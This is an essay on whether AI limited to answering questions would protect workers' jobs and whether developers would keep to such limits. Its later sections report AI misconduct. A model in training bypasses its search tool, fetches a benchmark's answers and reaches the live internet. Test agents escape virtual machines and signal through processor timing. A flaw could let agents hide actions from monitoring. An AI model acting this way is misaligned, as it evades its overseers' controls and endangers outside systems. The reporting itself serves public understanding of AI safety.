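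An oracle can't settle what people should want. It can tell a patient that one operation offers a longer life and another a lower risk of paralysis, and it may even predict which choice she would regret. The choice is still hers, but nobody pays her for making it. Doctors are paid for their judgement largely because patients don't know what each operation would do, and an oracle can provide that information.

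### Checking the answers

If the oracle supplies both the answer and the advice on using it, people might still earn a living by checking both. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* compares the cost of automating a task with the cost of verifying the result. Cheaper computing keeps reducing the cost of automation, but verification stays expensive because it takes an experienced person's time and sometimes a long wait to see how things turn out. The paper therefore predicts that pay will shift towards people who can tell a sound result from one that only looks sound.

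But a more accurate oracle makes each check less valuable. Suppose a wrong answer about a roof beam costs a builder $10,000. If the oracle is wrong 5 percent of the time, a perfect check is worth $500, so an engineer who charges $200 is worth hiring. If the oracle is wrong 1 percent of the time, the check is worth only $100 and the builder stops paying for it. Builders would hire the engineer again only if they used the better oracle to attempt riskier roofs. If a mistake then cost $1 million, a check would be worth $10,000 even if the oracle were wrong only 1 percent of the time.

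An honest oracle could further reduce the demand for checking by reporting how sure it is of each answer. If it is less than 99 percent sure about only one beam in twenty, the builder can send that one to the engineer and use the rest unchecked. This works only if the oracle's confidence is justified, which someone has to test from time to time.

The builder could also have another AI check the oracle's answers. If the oracle is wrong once in 100 answers and an independent checker catches nine mistakes out of ten, one answer in 1,000 will be wrong and get through. A second copy of the same oracle would probably approve most of the first one's mistakes, so the rate would stay close to one in 100. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* warns that using AI to verify AI creates false confidence for this reason. The warning applies less to checkers that don't share the oracle's training, such as a program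 that calculates the load on the beam.

The paper also gives two reasons why human checkers might not last. One is that people learn to check work by doing it. If the oracle takes over the calculations junior engineers used to practise on, there will be fewer senior engineers in twenty years. That would raise the pay of those who remain but leave more answers unchecked.

The other reason is that checking produces training data, because each correction an engineer makes can help train the oracle's replacement. An engineer who foresees this might refuse to make corrections, but that achieves very little if nine colleagues keep selling theirs, so she may as well take the money while the work lasts. The paper describes this as a problem for experts who supervise agents, but it seems to apply just as well to those who correct an oracle.

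### Hands and signatures

An oracle by definition can't do physical work, but it can make the people who do it easier to replace. Acemoglu and colleagues imagine an AI tool that uses helmet cameras and other sensors to guide untrained people through aircraft maintenance, so that "any kid with a screwdriver" can do it. In 2024, the United States had 161,000 aircraft technicians with median pay of $79,000, most of it for their training and certification. With such a tool, airlines would have no reason to keep paying for those skills. Acemoglu and colleagues expect technicians' pay to fall as a result, even if robots never become able to do the work and airlines hire more people.

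Their explanation is that expertise earns high pay only if it is both necessary and scarce. School crossing guards protect lives, but almost anyone can learn the job in a few days, and they typically earn around $40,000. Air traffic controllers need years of training and earn about $145,000. An oracle that could guide a newcomer through a controller's job would leave the work just as necessary but make the ability to do it far less scarce.

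An oracle AI would raise the pay of some newcomers who might otherwise have taken lower-paid jobs, such as stacking shelves. This fits Ide and Talamàs's model, in which an adviser helps the least knowledgeable people most. An oracle would help less with work that requires manual practice, such as stitching an artery, because someone who has never held a needle couldn't do it even with exact instructions.

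Legal responsibility also seems to require a person, since an oracle has no money to pay damages. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* argues that in fields such as medicine and structural engineering, customers will pay less for the answer and more for someone to guarantee it. A doctor or engineer would then earn her fee by checking the AI's work and staking her reputation on it.

But the guarantor does not have to be a worker. The paper says that a firm can give the guarantee, and a large firm has some advantages. An insurer that covers 10,000 buildings can absorb the loss from an occasional collapse, and an accurate oracle would help it set the premium. Most of the payment for taking responsibility would then go to the insurer's owners.

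A law requiring a named engineer to sign every design would preserve some jobs even if the signature added nothing. It would preserve few if engineers signed designs without reading them. An engineer who checks each design properly might sign five a week, but one who trusts the oracle could sign 200 and so replace forty who check.

### New tasks or wider access to old ones

Judgement, checking, physical work and responsibility all belong to jobs that exist today. Workers might do better in jobs that don't exist yet. Acemoglu and colleagues sort technologies into five categories according to what they do to human expertise, and find only one that is unambiguously good for workers. An oracle could fall into any of the five, depending on the question:

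| Category | Example from Acemoglu and colleagues | Effect on the value of expertise | What an oracle might do for an electrician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting | An electric cable stripper replaces a manual one | Up or down, depending on prices | Find the right wiring diagram in seconds |
| Capital-augmenting | A lighter, faster cable stripper | Up or down, depending on prices | Design a better cable stripper |
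| Automation | A robot that installs cables | Down | Do the calculations she used to charge for |
| Expertise-levelling | A blood-oxygen sensor that lets a technician do what took several specialists | Up for newcomers, often down for specialists | Tell her apprentice how to find a difficult fault |
| New task-creating | Fibre-optic cables and computer networks, which need new installation skills | Up | Invent a heating system that nobody yet knows how to install |

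An oracle can automate work without taking actions, because much of what people sell is answers. A tax adviser or translator sells almost nothing else, whereas answers are a smaller part of what an electrician sells. For the electrician, an oracle would therefore mainly make her expertise available to other people.

The value of human work also depends on whether a tool replaces expertise or builds on it. The paper that describes the aircraft maintenance tool for untrained people also describes an assistant that suggests tests and procedures to a trained technician and helps her take on rarer faults. Both tools mainly give advice, so a rule that limited AI to answering questions would allow both, even though the first makes her training unnecessary and the second makes it more useful.

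A Schneider Electric tool of the second sort suggests repairs to electricians and engineers, who can correct its recommendations. It has reportedly halved the time engineers need to write maintenance reports. Acemoglu and colleagues expect it to raise demand for both occupations, but they have no data on its effect on wages. They also acknowledge that it could let more people do the work and increase competition between novices and experienced staff.

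New tasks have historically done the most to offset automation. In 2018, more than six in ten American workers were in occupational specialties that did not exist in 1940. An oracle could help create more new tasks by inventing products that need new kinds of installation and repair. It could also help people qualify for the work. The third imagined tool in the paper trains aircraft technicians to maintain spacecraft, a field where demand is growing and there are almost no existing workers to displace.

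However, new work pays well only while few people can do it. Amazon created more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, most of them in warehouses and delivery. Many of these jobs were arguably new, but people could learn them quickly and the pay was low. An oracle might keep pay low for more demanding work too, by making it quicker to learn. If it invents a heating system, it can probably explain how to install it to anyone who asks, so the first installers' knowledge would not stay rare for long.

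Installers would keep their advantage longer if the oracle's knowledge of the system were incomplete. They might discover that the pipes leak in old houses, or that the controls confuse elderly customers, and they could charge for knowing what to do about it. Once their repair records became training data, everyone else could get that knowledge by asking the oracle.

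## What studies of AI assistants at work have found

Nobody can yet study people who work with a superhuman oracle, so the closest existing case is an AI assistant that gives an employee advice and leaves the action to her. For example, a program might draft a reply for a support agent or estimate how likely a radiologist's X-ray is to show pneumonia, but its output has no effect until the person uses it.

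These assistants differ from the oracles that safety researchers propose. They know much less than a highly capable oracle would, and companies usually train the chat models among them on human text and human ratings, not for accuracy alone. Employers can also replace an assistant with an agent as soon as one is good enough, which they couldn't do in an economy limited to oracles. Today's job figures therefore mix the effects of advice with those of automation.

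### Support agents with suggested replies

The best-known gains come from customer support. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied a company that gave its support workers an AI assistant, which suggested replies during live conversations that the workers could use or ignore. The company introduced the assistant in stages, so the economists could compare workers who had it with those who didn't yet. According to *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), workers with the assistant resolved about 14 percent more issues per hour. *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023), a literature review, reports a sample of 5,179 workers and says that customers' mood improved and fewer workers quit. The study first circulated in 2023 and was published in 2025, so the model behind the assistant is several generations old.

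New and less skilled agents gained much more than average, while the most skilled gained little. *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* (2026) reports the economists' explanation that the assistant partly spread the practices of stronger agents to everyone else. For example, a new agent can learn the usual fix for a failed upload from the assistant's suggestion, but a colleague who has used that fix for years learns nothing from it. Ide and Talamàs's model predicts this pattern for an AI that only advises. It also predicts lower pay for the experts whose help beginners no longer need, which data on output per hour can't test.

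*Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes a more recent field experiment in customer service at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. The AI improved how staff dealt with customers but not how often the underlying problem got solved, and it disrupted the work of the best staff. According to the same paper, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied technical support for businesses, where conversations are fairly long and complex. This may explain part of the difference between the two studies' results, since knowing the right fix settles a technical question, but knowing why a parcel is late doesn't make it arrive.

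### Radiologists with an AI's prediction

Radiologists are a harder test because they often know something about the patient that the AI doesn't. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) ran an experiment that varied whether professional radiologists saw an AI's prediction and whether they saw contextual information, such as the patient's history. A later analysis of the data covers 140 of the radiologists. An AI that only reports how likely a disease is resembles a Scientist AI more than a chatbot does.

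The contextual information made the radiologists more accurate, but the AI's predictions did not help on average. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the lack of benefit from the predictions to two mistakes the radiologists made when combining the evidence.

One mistake radiologists made was to give the AI too little weight. Suppose 10 percent of patients have pneumonia, which is odds of 1 to 9, and the AI detects a faint pattern that is nine times as common in patients with pneumonia as in those without it. The odds should rise to 9 to 9, or 50 percent. A radiologist who trusts the AI too little might only triple the odds, to 3 to 9, or 25 percent.

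The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as independent of what they saw themselves. Suppose a radiologist notices a shadow that is four times as common in patients with pneumonia, which raises the odds of pneumonia from 1:9 to 4:9, or 31 percent. The AI's prediction, based on the same shadow, is also 31 percent. It gives her no new information, but if she treats it as separate evidence, she multiplies the odds by four again and gets 16:9, or 64 percent.

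Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can unlearn these mistakes, a hospital should usually give each case either to a radiologist or to the AI, rather than to a radiologist with AI advice. The AI might take the X-rays it is nearly certain about and leave the rest to radiologists. This recommendation is awkward for advocates of oracles, because for those X-rays the AI's answer would take effect without anyone reviewing it first.

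Agarwal and colleagues report the same findings in a version of the paper dated August 2026. Because this is a revision of the earlier work, it adds little evidence about how radiologists would fare with newer models.

### When corrections lower accuracy

The radiologists' results were not unusual. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 100 experiments, with over 300 measured effects, to compare people and AI working together with whichever of the two did better alone. On average, the combination did worse by 0.23 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). A typical result for the combination would therefore rank at about the 41st percentile of results for the better partner alone.

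This is a stricter test than asking whether the AI helped the person. Suppose a clerk spots 70 percent of forged receipts, an AI spots 90 percent, and the two together spot 85 percent. The clerk improves by 15 percentage points with the AI's help, but the pair still does 5 points worse than the AI alone. That 5-point loss matters to an employer who already has the AI and is deciding whether to keep the clerk.

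Vaccaro and colleagues also found that adding the AI improved people's work when people were better at the task, but adding people lowered the AI's performance when the AI was better. The experiments are old by the standards of the field, and the second result presumably applies to more tasks as models improve.

Some arithmetic shows how a competent reviewer can become a liability. Suppose an AI's answers are right with probability a. A reviewer corrects a share c of the wrong answers but also spoils a share s of the right ones. After her review, an answer is right with probability

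a + (1 − a)c − as

The reviewer helps only if (1 − a) × c is larger than a × s. The table shows results per 1,000 answers for a reviewer who corrects half of the wrong answers and spoils 5 percent of the right ones.

| Right answers from the AI | Wrong answers she corrects | Right answers she spoils | Right answers after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 100 | 40 | 860 |
| 900 | 50 | 45 | 905 |
| 960 | 20 | 48 | 932 |
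| 980 | 10 | 49 | 941 |

The reviewer's skill is the same in every row. She stops being useful once the AI is right about 91 percent of the time, because she has fewer mistakes to catch and more correct answers that she might wrongly change. Above that level, her employer would get more accurate results without her.

She could learn to overrule the AI less often, but unless she can tell which answers to doubt, she would also catch fewer mistakes. If she approved every answer, she would add nothing. Having information that the AI lacks would keep her useful for longer, as contextual information did for the radiologists, but a hospital can often give the patient's history to the AI too.

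The employer may also be right to keep her if some mistakes matter far more than others. In the last row she catches 10 mistakes and makes 49. If each mistake she catches would have killed a patient and each one she makes leads to a second scan, she is well worth her salary even though she lowers the average.

### Developers who now mostly review

Software companies record who wrote each change and who checked it, which makes them a good place to study how people move from doing work to checking it. Their coding agents edit files and run tests as well as giving advice, so these studies describe what can happen when an employer uses more than an oracle.

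*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling pull requests per engineer within a year. (A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues can review before it becomes part of the product.) The developers used two commercial AI tools, Cursor and Claude Code. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, two months after the release of Anthropic's Opus 4.6.

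Monthly output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Some of that rise might have happened without AI, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output with their own output in earlier months and with that of coworkers whose use of AI had not changed. Their preferred estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. About 12 percent of extra output came as soon as a developer started using the tools, and the rest built up with use. The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. Two alternative methods gave smaller effects that were not clearly different from zero.

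The median size of a pull request rose from 35 lines to 61, so the extra pull requests did not come just from splitting the same work into smaller pieces. The gains for junior, senior and more advanced engineers were statistically indistinguishable, whereas in customer support beginners had gained most. Managers, many of whom had written little code before, had the largest gain.

Other studies of developers have had conflicting results on whether there is any gain. He et al. cite experiments in which AI made people 21 to 56 percent faster on isolated tasks, and a field study in which it made experienced open-source developers 19 percent slower. They consider their own company close to a best case because it wanted its staff to use AI and set no limit on what they could spend.

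By April 2026, AI was writing about 90 percent of the company's pull requests. The share that a person reviewed had fallen from 89 to 68 percent, while the share that an AI reviewed had risen from about 19 to 84 percent. The share of pull requests on which a human reviewer commented had also fallen, from about 39 to 21 percent.

Although these shares fell, the agents have so far increased the total amount of human review. The company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, so people were reviewing roughly 2.4 times as many and commenting on about 1.7 times as many. But developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes than before, which gives the company little reason to restore the reviews it dropped. He and his colleagues warn that this measure misses many kinds of defect.

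Open-source projects, where volunteers do much of the reviewing, have even fewer records of human checking. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that agents had written for popular projects and found no recorded review for 61 percent of them, though some maintainers may have read a change without leaving a comment. Agents wrote 72 percent of the review comments. *On Autopilot* (2026) looked at pull requests that people had written with AI and found that 79 percent of the accepted ones had no review or comment from anyone else.

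### Jobs for young workers

Higher output per worker can lead an employer to hire more people or fewer. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use US payroll records to see which has happened. Their main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and includes 3.5 to 5 million employees each month. They rank occupations by exposure to AI, meaning how far language models could take over or speed up the tasks involved.

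The study found no widespread loss of jobs. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and June 2026, employment rose by about 6 percent across the sample and by about 4 percent in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

Workers aged 22 to 25 are the exception. Since 2022, their employment has fallen by about 11 percent in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and risen by about 10 percent in the rest. The exposed occupations therefore have 19 percent fewer young workers than if they had kept pace with the rest. With data to July 2025, the shortfall was 15 percent. Firms have mostly hired fewer young people and have not dismissed more of them, and base pay has hardly changed. Older workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap.

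The August 2026 update also separates automating from assisting uses. It relies on Anthropic's Economic Index, which sorts conversations with Claude by task and by whether the user hands the task over or works on it with the model. Brynjolfsson and colleagues included both kinds of use, and the overall amount of use, in one calculation. Among 22-to-25-year-olds, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower in occupations one standard deviation higher on automating use. The difference was smaller for each older group up to age 50. Assisting use was not clearly associated with growth for young workers, but was associated with about 2 percentage points more growth for people aged 41 to 49.

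The March 2025 edition of the index, on which the main results are based, covers only Claude's consumer app, which was then mostly a chat window. Much of what the index counts as automation was therefore work by an AI that only gave answers, so automating use should not be equated with agents, or assisting use with oracles.

The index also suggests that people used Claude most in occupations where they tended to hand tasks over. Occupations in the lowest group for automating use averaged 0.05 percent of all conversations each, compared with 0.73 percent in the highest group. These averages can't be used to calculate the share of all work that people delegate, and findings from the company He and colleagues studied can't be generalized to a typical office.

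Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces codified knowledge, found in textbooks and written procedures, and complements tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice. Employment of young workers has grown more slowly in occupations that depend on codified knowledge, while experienced workers have done better in those that depend on tacit knowledge. An oracle trained on written records would probably also be strongest at codified knowledge, so limiting AI to answering questions would not by itself protect beginners.

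### Remote work and other explanations

All these results are correlations, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues say. Exposed occupations differ from others in many respects, such as employing far more graduates. Employment of young workers grew 18 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of graduates reduces the gap to 9 points. Education may explain half the gap, or AI may mostly affect educated work, in which case the adjustment removes part of the effect it is meant to isolate.

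The firms in the payroll data may also not be typical. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations was 13 points in that data but only about 2 points in a large national survey, where it was not clearly different from zero.

Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, argue that researchers have blamed AI for the effects of remote work. The jobs most exposed to AI are largely those that people can do from home. Software developers, for example, rank near the top on both measures, and electricians near the bottom. Remote work also gives firms a reason to avoid hiring beginners, who need supervision and learn more slowly away from experienced colleagues.

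Lambert and Schindler's data cover 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. Taken separately, exposure to AI and exposure to remote work each predict a fall in the junior share of new hires. An increase of two standard deviations in either goes with a fall of about 5 percentage points by 2025. When the two are included together, the effect of remote work remains, but the effect of AI shrinks sharply and is often indistinguishable from zero. Firms that had actually offered remote work in 2021 and 2022 also later hired relatively fewer juniors.

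The timing supports them. David Deming, an economist at Harvard, says in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) that junior hiring started to decline about six months before the release of ChatGPT. But he also connects the two explanations. In Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, he argues that remote work broke junior jobs into routine tasks in a form machines can read, which made it easier for AI to take them over later.

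Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that exposed occupations were already falling behind less exposed ones before ChatGPT, after a boom early in the pandemic. But by November 2022 the boom had reversed and the gap was back to roughly its 2018 and 2019 level. It then widened by 17 or 18 points. Adjusting for remote work reduces their estimate only from 18 points to 15. They also repeated Lambert and Schindler's calculation as closely as the payroll data allowed, and AI exposure still predicted a fall in the junior share of new hires. Some of the disagreement may come from how the studies define juniors, since the payroll study uses age, while Lambert and Schindler use position and work history.

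The difference between automating and assisting use is harder to explain by remote work, because working from home makes beginners harder to train whether their colleagues hand tasks to Claude or discuss them with it. But the occupations in which people hand tasks over may contain more routine work, which firms could have been cutting for other reasons.

Unemployment figures show less sign of an effect from AI. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used a monthly US household survey to study graduates aged 22 to 25 in June, July and August 2026, the months when a new class looks for work. Their unemployment rate was 7.3 percent, according to a Greek news report, reporter.gr's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη «σκοτώνει» θέσεις εργασίας για τους αποφοίτους πανεπιστημίων*. Fairlie and Wu found no spike compared with earlier summers, and no significant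 rise compared with older graduates or with young people without a degree. The results were similar when they included graduates who wanted a job but weren't searching. They also found some evidence that unemployment was higher in occupations suited to remote work.

This doesn't directly contradict the payroll study. If a graduate can't find a programming job and becomes a restaurant manager instead, there is one fewer worker in an exposed occupation, but she isn't counted as unemployed. A household survey also includes relatively few recent graduates, so it could miss a modest effect.

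The Economic Policy Institute (EPI), a US think tank, reports in *Class of 2026* that unemployment has risen over three years for young people both with and without degrees. EPI doubts that AI is the cause, because those without degrees are considerably less likely to work in jobs exposed to AI. The economist Joshua Mask found that new workers earn less in occupations exposed to remote work, but he found no consistent harm in occupations exposed to AI, according to Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work not AI may be hurting* (2026).

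Young people's employment seems to have weakened in occupations exposed to AI. The cautious reading is that AI caused some of this, but how much is unsettled.

### From a gain this year to a job in ten years

Studies of assisted workers measure people who already have the job, usually with one generation of AI. They give only weak support to the hope that an oracle would complement human labour, because that hope is about how many people firms will want to employ, and what they will pay them, as the AI keeps improving.

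If each support agent resolves 14 percent more issues an hour but customers report no more issues than before, a company that had 100 agents needs only 88. If it cut the other 12 jobs, a study of the remaining 88 agents would show the productivity gain but not the job losses.

Customer service is one of the two occupations that SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, uses to illustrate the decline in jobs for young workers. Beginners gained most from the assistant that Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied, yet firms seem to have become less keen to hire beginners for that sort of work. The comparison is loose, because the beginners in the assistant study were new to the job, while those in SIEPR's data were young. Even so, it suggests that a gain in workers' output may not bring a gain in demand for them.

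The best evidence for complementarity comes from experienced workers, whose employment has grown faster in occupations where people use AI to assist them. The difference is only about 2 percentage points, and nobody has shown that AI caused it. It also depends on experience that these workers gained in junior jobs before AI assistants existed.

A larger problem is that whether a person adds anything depends on how good the AI is. An experiment can correctly find that a reviewer complements a weak AI, even though she would make a stronger AI's answers worse. Most of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled used systems that newer ones have surpassed, and experiments with today's models could become outdated in the same way.

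Limiting AI to answering questions would delay the loss of some jobs, since people would still have to act on the answers. But it would not preserve the work of improving those answers. If a hospital's AI read X-rays more accurately without a radiologist's corrections, the hospital might keep a radiologist to sign the reports, but it would have little reason to pay for her years of training.

Better studies would follow the same occupation through several generations of models and record pay and headcount as well as output. Ideally, they would also compare firms that allow AI only to give advice with firms that allow AI agents. The study by He and colleagues comes closest to following workers this way, with 28 months of data covering three major model releases. It could not separate the effect of better models from the effect of practice, because developers were using the tools more heavily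 every month as the new models arrived.

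## Whether companies and states would stop at oracles

Soon, few firms may limit AI to giving advice, because agents can make money for both the companies that sell them and those that buy them. Even if oracles are safer, they might remain in use only where a law or an agreement protects them.

### Two developers in one market

Suppose two developers, North and South, sell all the advanced AI in a market. Each must choose whether to sell only oracles or release agents as well. The table shows annual profits in billions of dollars, with North's first.

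| | South sells only oracles | South releases agents |
|---|---|---|
| North sells only oracles | 10, 10 | 4, 14 |
| North releases agents | 14, 4 | 7, 7 |

If South sells only oracles, North earns 14 by releasing agents and 10 by holding back. If South releases agents, North earns 7 by doing the same and 4 by holding back. North therefore earns more by releasing agents, whatever South does. South faces the same choice, so both release agents and earn 7 each, although they would have earned 10 each if neither had. They earn less because both now pay for extra computing and security, and neither has won customers from the other.

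Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The economist Kaushik Basu, in *Is an AI-pocalypse inevitable?*, argues that it could defeat even sensible proposals for restraint if each company acts alone. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals at a staff meeting in September 2026, but adds that agreement may be difficult. It also reports that OpenAI had stopped taking new subscribers to its $200 plan because heavy use of its Astra model was straining its computers. A company with that much demand has a lot to lose by pausing alone.

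The dilemma depends on the 7 in the last cell. Agents might enlarge the market so much that each developer earns 12 after releasing them. Neither would then have a financial reason for a joint halt, though both might still want one for fear of a catastrophe, which is the reason AI leaders usually give.

### What could change the payoffs

Liability could make it more profitable to hold agents back. Suppose each developer's agents do $5 billion of damage to outsiders in an average year and courts make the developer pay for it. Releasing agents then earns $9 billion if the rival has only oracles and $2 billion if the rival has agents. Holding back earns $10 billion in the first case and $4 billion in the second, so both developers hold back. A smaller liability may stop only one of them. At $3.5 billion, North gains by releasing agents if South has none ($10.5 billion against $10 billion), but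 loses by it if South has already released its own ($3.5 billion against $4 billion).

Courts can't collect more than a company has. The $5 billion might be the average yearly cost of a disaster that has a 1 percent chance of happening each year and would do $500 billion of damage. A developer worth $100 billion would then expect to pay only $1 billion a year, and would release its agents anyway. Compulsory insurance could restore the incentive not to release them, if any insurer could afford to cover such a loss.

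Accidents can also frighten customers. If distrust cuts the profit from agents by 30 percent, North earns 9.8 from releasing them when South has only oracles and 4.9 when South has agents too. North then prefers to hold back as long as South does. An agreement becomes much easier to keep, because neither side gains by breaking it and each only needs to be sure that the other will hold back. There is little sign of distrust on this scale so far. OpenAI was turning away subscribers about two months after its agents broke into Hugging Face.

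Developers that compete year after year can also retaliate. If South responds to North's agents by releasing its own a year later, North gains 4 in the first year and loses 3 in every later year, so by the third year it has lost more than it gained. This threat works only if South can catch up, which it could not do if North used its agents to build the next generation of AI faster than anyone could follow.

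### Why buyers might prefer agents

Acemoglu and colleagues give a reason why some firms might stop at advice even if no law required it. An adviser that is sometimes wrong can still help someone who knows the job, whereas a system that works unsupervised has to be right nearly every time. If an agent gets each step right 99 percent of the time and its errors are independent, it completes a 50-step job without a mistake in about 61 percent of attempts. At 99.9 percent per step, it does so in about 95 percent. The advantage of an adviser therefore shrinks quickly as agents become more reliable.

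In some software firms, such as the one He and colleagues studied, agents already write most of the code. Consumers can also use agents such as OpenAI's Dots, which browse the web and operate apps for them, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. It is much less clear how far agents have spread in other industries. Acemoglu and colleagues say there are no authoritative estimates of how much AI work aims at automation, but anecdotal evidence suggests that a great deal of it does.

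Some buyers may want agents even where an oracle would produce more. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that managers can gain from technology that makes well-paid staff easier to replace. For example, suppose a team produces $20 million a year with an oracle. Its members are hard to replace, so they earn $12 million and leave the firm $8 million. Agents would produce only $18 million but cost $9 million, so the firm would keep $9 million and profit more despite the lower output. An oracle that made workers more valuable could strengthen this motive by raising their pay.

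Developers have their own reasons to keep selling automation. The leading ones have built their skills and sales around it, and start-ups that depend on them tend to follow. Many AI researchers also think the goal of their field is to build a machine that outperforms people at everything. Acemoglu and colleagues say this belief is one cause of underinvestment in AI that supports workers.

### OpenAI's pause on tools

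In September 2026, OpenAI temporarily stopped letting its most capable models act, even inside the company. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* attributes the pause to an incident on 20 September, when a model in training was supposed to search a stored copy of the web for information about a person. When its search tool returned irrelevant results, the model wrote code to query other search engines. It also guessed that the question came from a published test and downloaded the test's data to look for the answer. A gap in the network controls let it reach a public chatbot on the live internet.

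OpenAI ended that training run and paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. (Inference means running a model after training.) This wording may mean that staff could still question the models without tools, which would in effect have made them oracles. The pause ended on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

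OpenAI then gave the models their tools back. Engadget reports that they can use browsers and run code during training, but only in an environment not connected to the live internet. OpenAI intends to keep this restriction until its safeguards "justify broader internet access", but has not explained what that would take. It is still training models to act, and many of its recent models are meant to power agents for customers.

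The pause seems to have applied only to OpenAI's own work, since the company described what resumed as training and "internal inference". Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that an earlier two-week pause, after the Hugging Face attack, also spared work on customer products. Even so, OpenAI wrote in August that securing its research environments had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". A company that accepts an eleven-day delay, about 3 percent of a year, might still refuse to give up agents permanently.

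The pause also shows how hard it would be for rivals to check a promise. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A rival that had paused in return could have kept waiting for those 22 days. The same article reports that METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

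OpenAI says it will slow or stop any system it can't make safe enough. As long as this commitment is voluntary, the company itself decides when it applies.

### Proposals to keep AI a tool

*Keep the Future Human*, an essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), proposes prohibiting by law any system that combines high intelligence, generality and autonomy until someone can guarantee that it is secure. Most other systems would remain legal. The chapter *Engineering the future* specifically permits general "passive 'oracles'", narrow systems, and general systems that are no better than people. An agent of roughly human ability might therefore be legal, so the plan is considerably looser than a rule that allows only oracles.

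Aguirre uses "guarantee" to mean a numerical probability of failure and a reason to believe it, as engineers provide in other safety-critical fields. He would also require people to stay closely involved in what a system does and to make the important decisions themselves.

The plan relies heavily on hard caps on the computing power that goes into a neural network and on the rate of computation, both enforced by law and hardware. Keep The Future Human argues that computing power is much easier to control than software, and that verification could assure each party that its rivals are not cheating, which is an assurance North and South lack. But a cap on computing power would stop a very large oracle and allow a smaller agent, so it doesn't favour oracles by itself. Aguirre's proposal to impose strict liability on developers of highly autonomous, general and capable systems does more to favour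 oracles.

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and founder of the Future of Life Institute, also argues for AI that remains a tool under human control. He and several other researchers have explored ways to prove mathematically that a program has a given property, for example that a person can shut it down. *Engineering the future* says that this is possible today for quite short programs and simple properties, and expresses the hope that AI will extend it to much more complex ones. In an interview with the Italian newspaper *Corriere della Sera*, Tegmark described the heads of the leading AI companies as trapped in a race because they see the danger but don't trust each other, and concluded that the rest of the world has to help them out. Governments would presumably have to demand the proofs before a system went on sale.

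Acemoglu and colleagues are mainly concerned with jobs, and none of their nine policy directions limits AI to answering questions. One is to use the government's buying power. Public insurance programmes paid for 43 percent of the $4.9 trillion the United States spent on health care in 2023, so their payment rules could favour AI that supports nurses. Another is to tax labour and software equally, since US taxes now fall much more heavily on labour.

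For example, a clerk might cost $50,000 a year before tax, and a program that does the same work $55,000. With a tax of 25 percent on labour and 5 percent on software, the clerk costs $62,500 and the program $57,750, so the firm buys the program. With 15 percent on both, the clerk costs $57,500 and the program $63,250, so the firm keeps the clerk. Equalising the rates would discourage any software that replaces workers, including an oracle that takes over a tax adviser's job.

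Their other suggestions include strengthening competition law, giving workers a say in how employers use AI, and legally protecting people whose work trains it. They also favour loosening licensing rules so that a nurse with an AI assistant could do some tasks now reserved for doctors.

| Measure | Proposed by | Who would enforce it | When it would apply | Would it favour oracles over agents? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
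| Caps on computing power | Aguirre | Governments, partly through chips | Training and operation | No |
| Strict liability | Aguirre | Courts | After deployment, when harm occurs | Yes, for very capable general systems |
| Proof that people can control a system | Tegmark and others | Presumably regulators | Before deployment | Only if agents are harder to prove safe |
| Public purchasing rules | Acemoglu and colleagues | Government agencies | Purchase and use | Only if agencies write them that way |
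| Equal taxes on labour and software | Acemoglu and colleagues | Tax authorities | When firms hire staff or buy software | No |

### Where answering ends

A law that limited AI to answering questions would need a definition that courts could apply, and ordinary chatbot features already make one hard to write. A live web search, for example, sends a message to someone else's computer, and that message can carry information out. An oracle could avoid this by searching a stored copy of the web, but it wouldn't know this morning's share prices unless someone added them.

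Code that an oracle runs on an isolated computer may not stay there. When OpenAI set agents to test its defences, some escaped from the virtual machines meant to contain them. Others communicated by changing how long a processor took to load data. A law that allowed an oracle to run code would have to specify how secure the isolation must be, and somebody would have to test that isolation.

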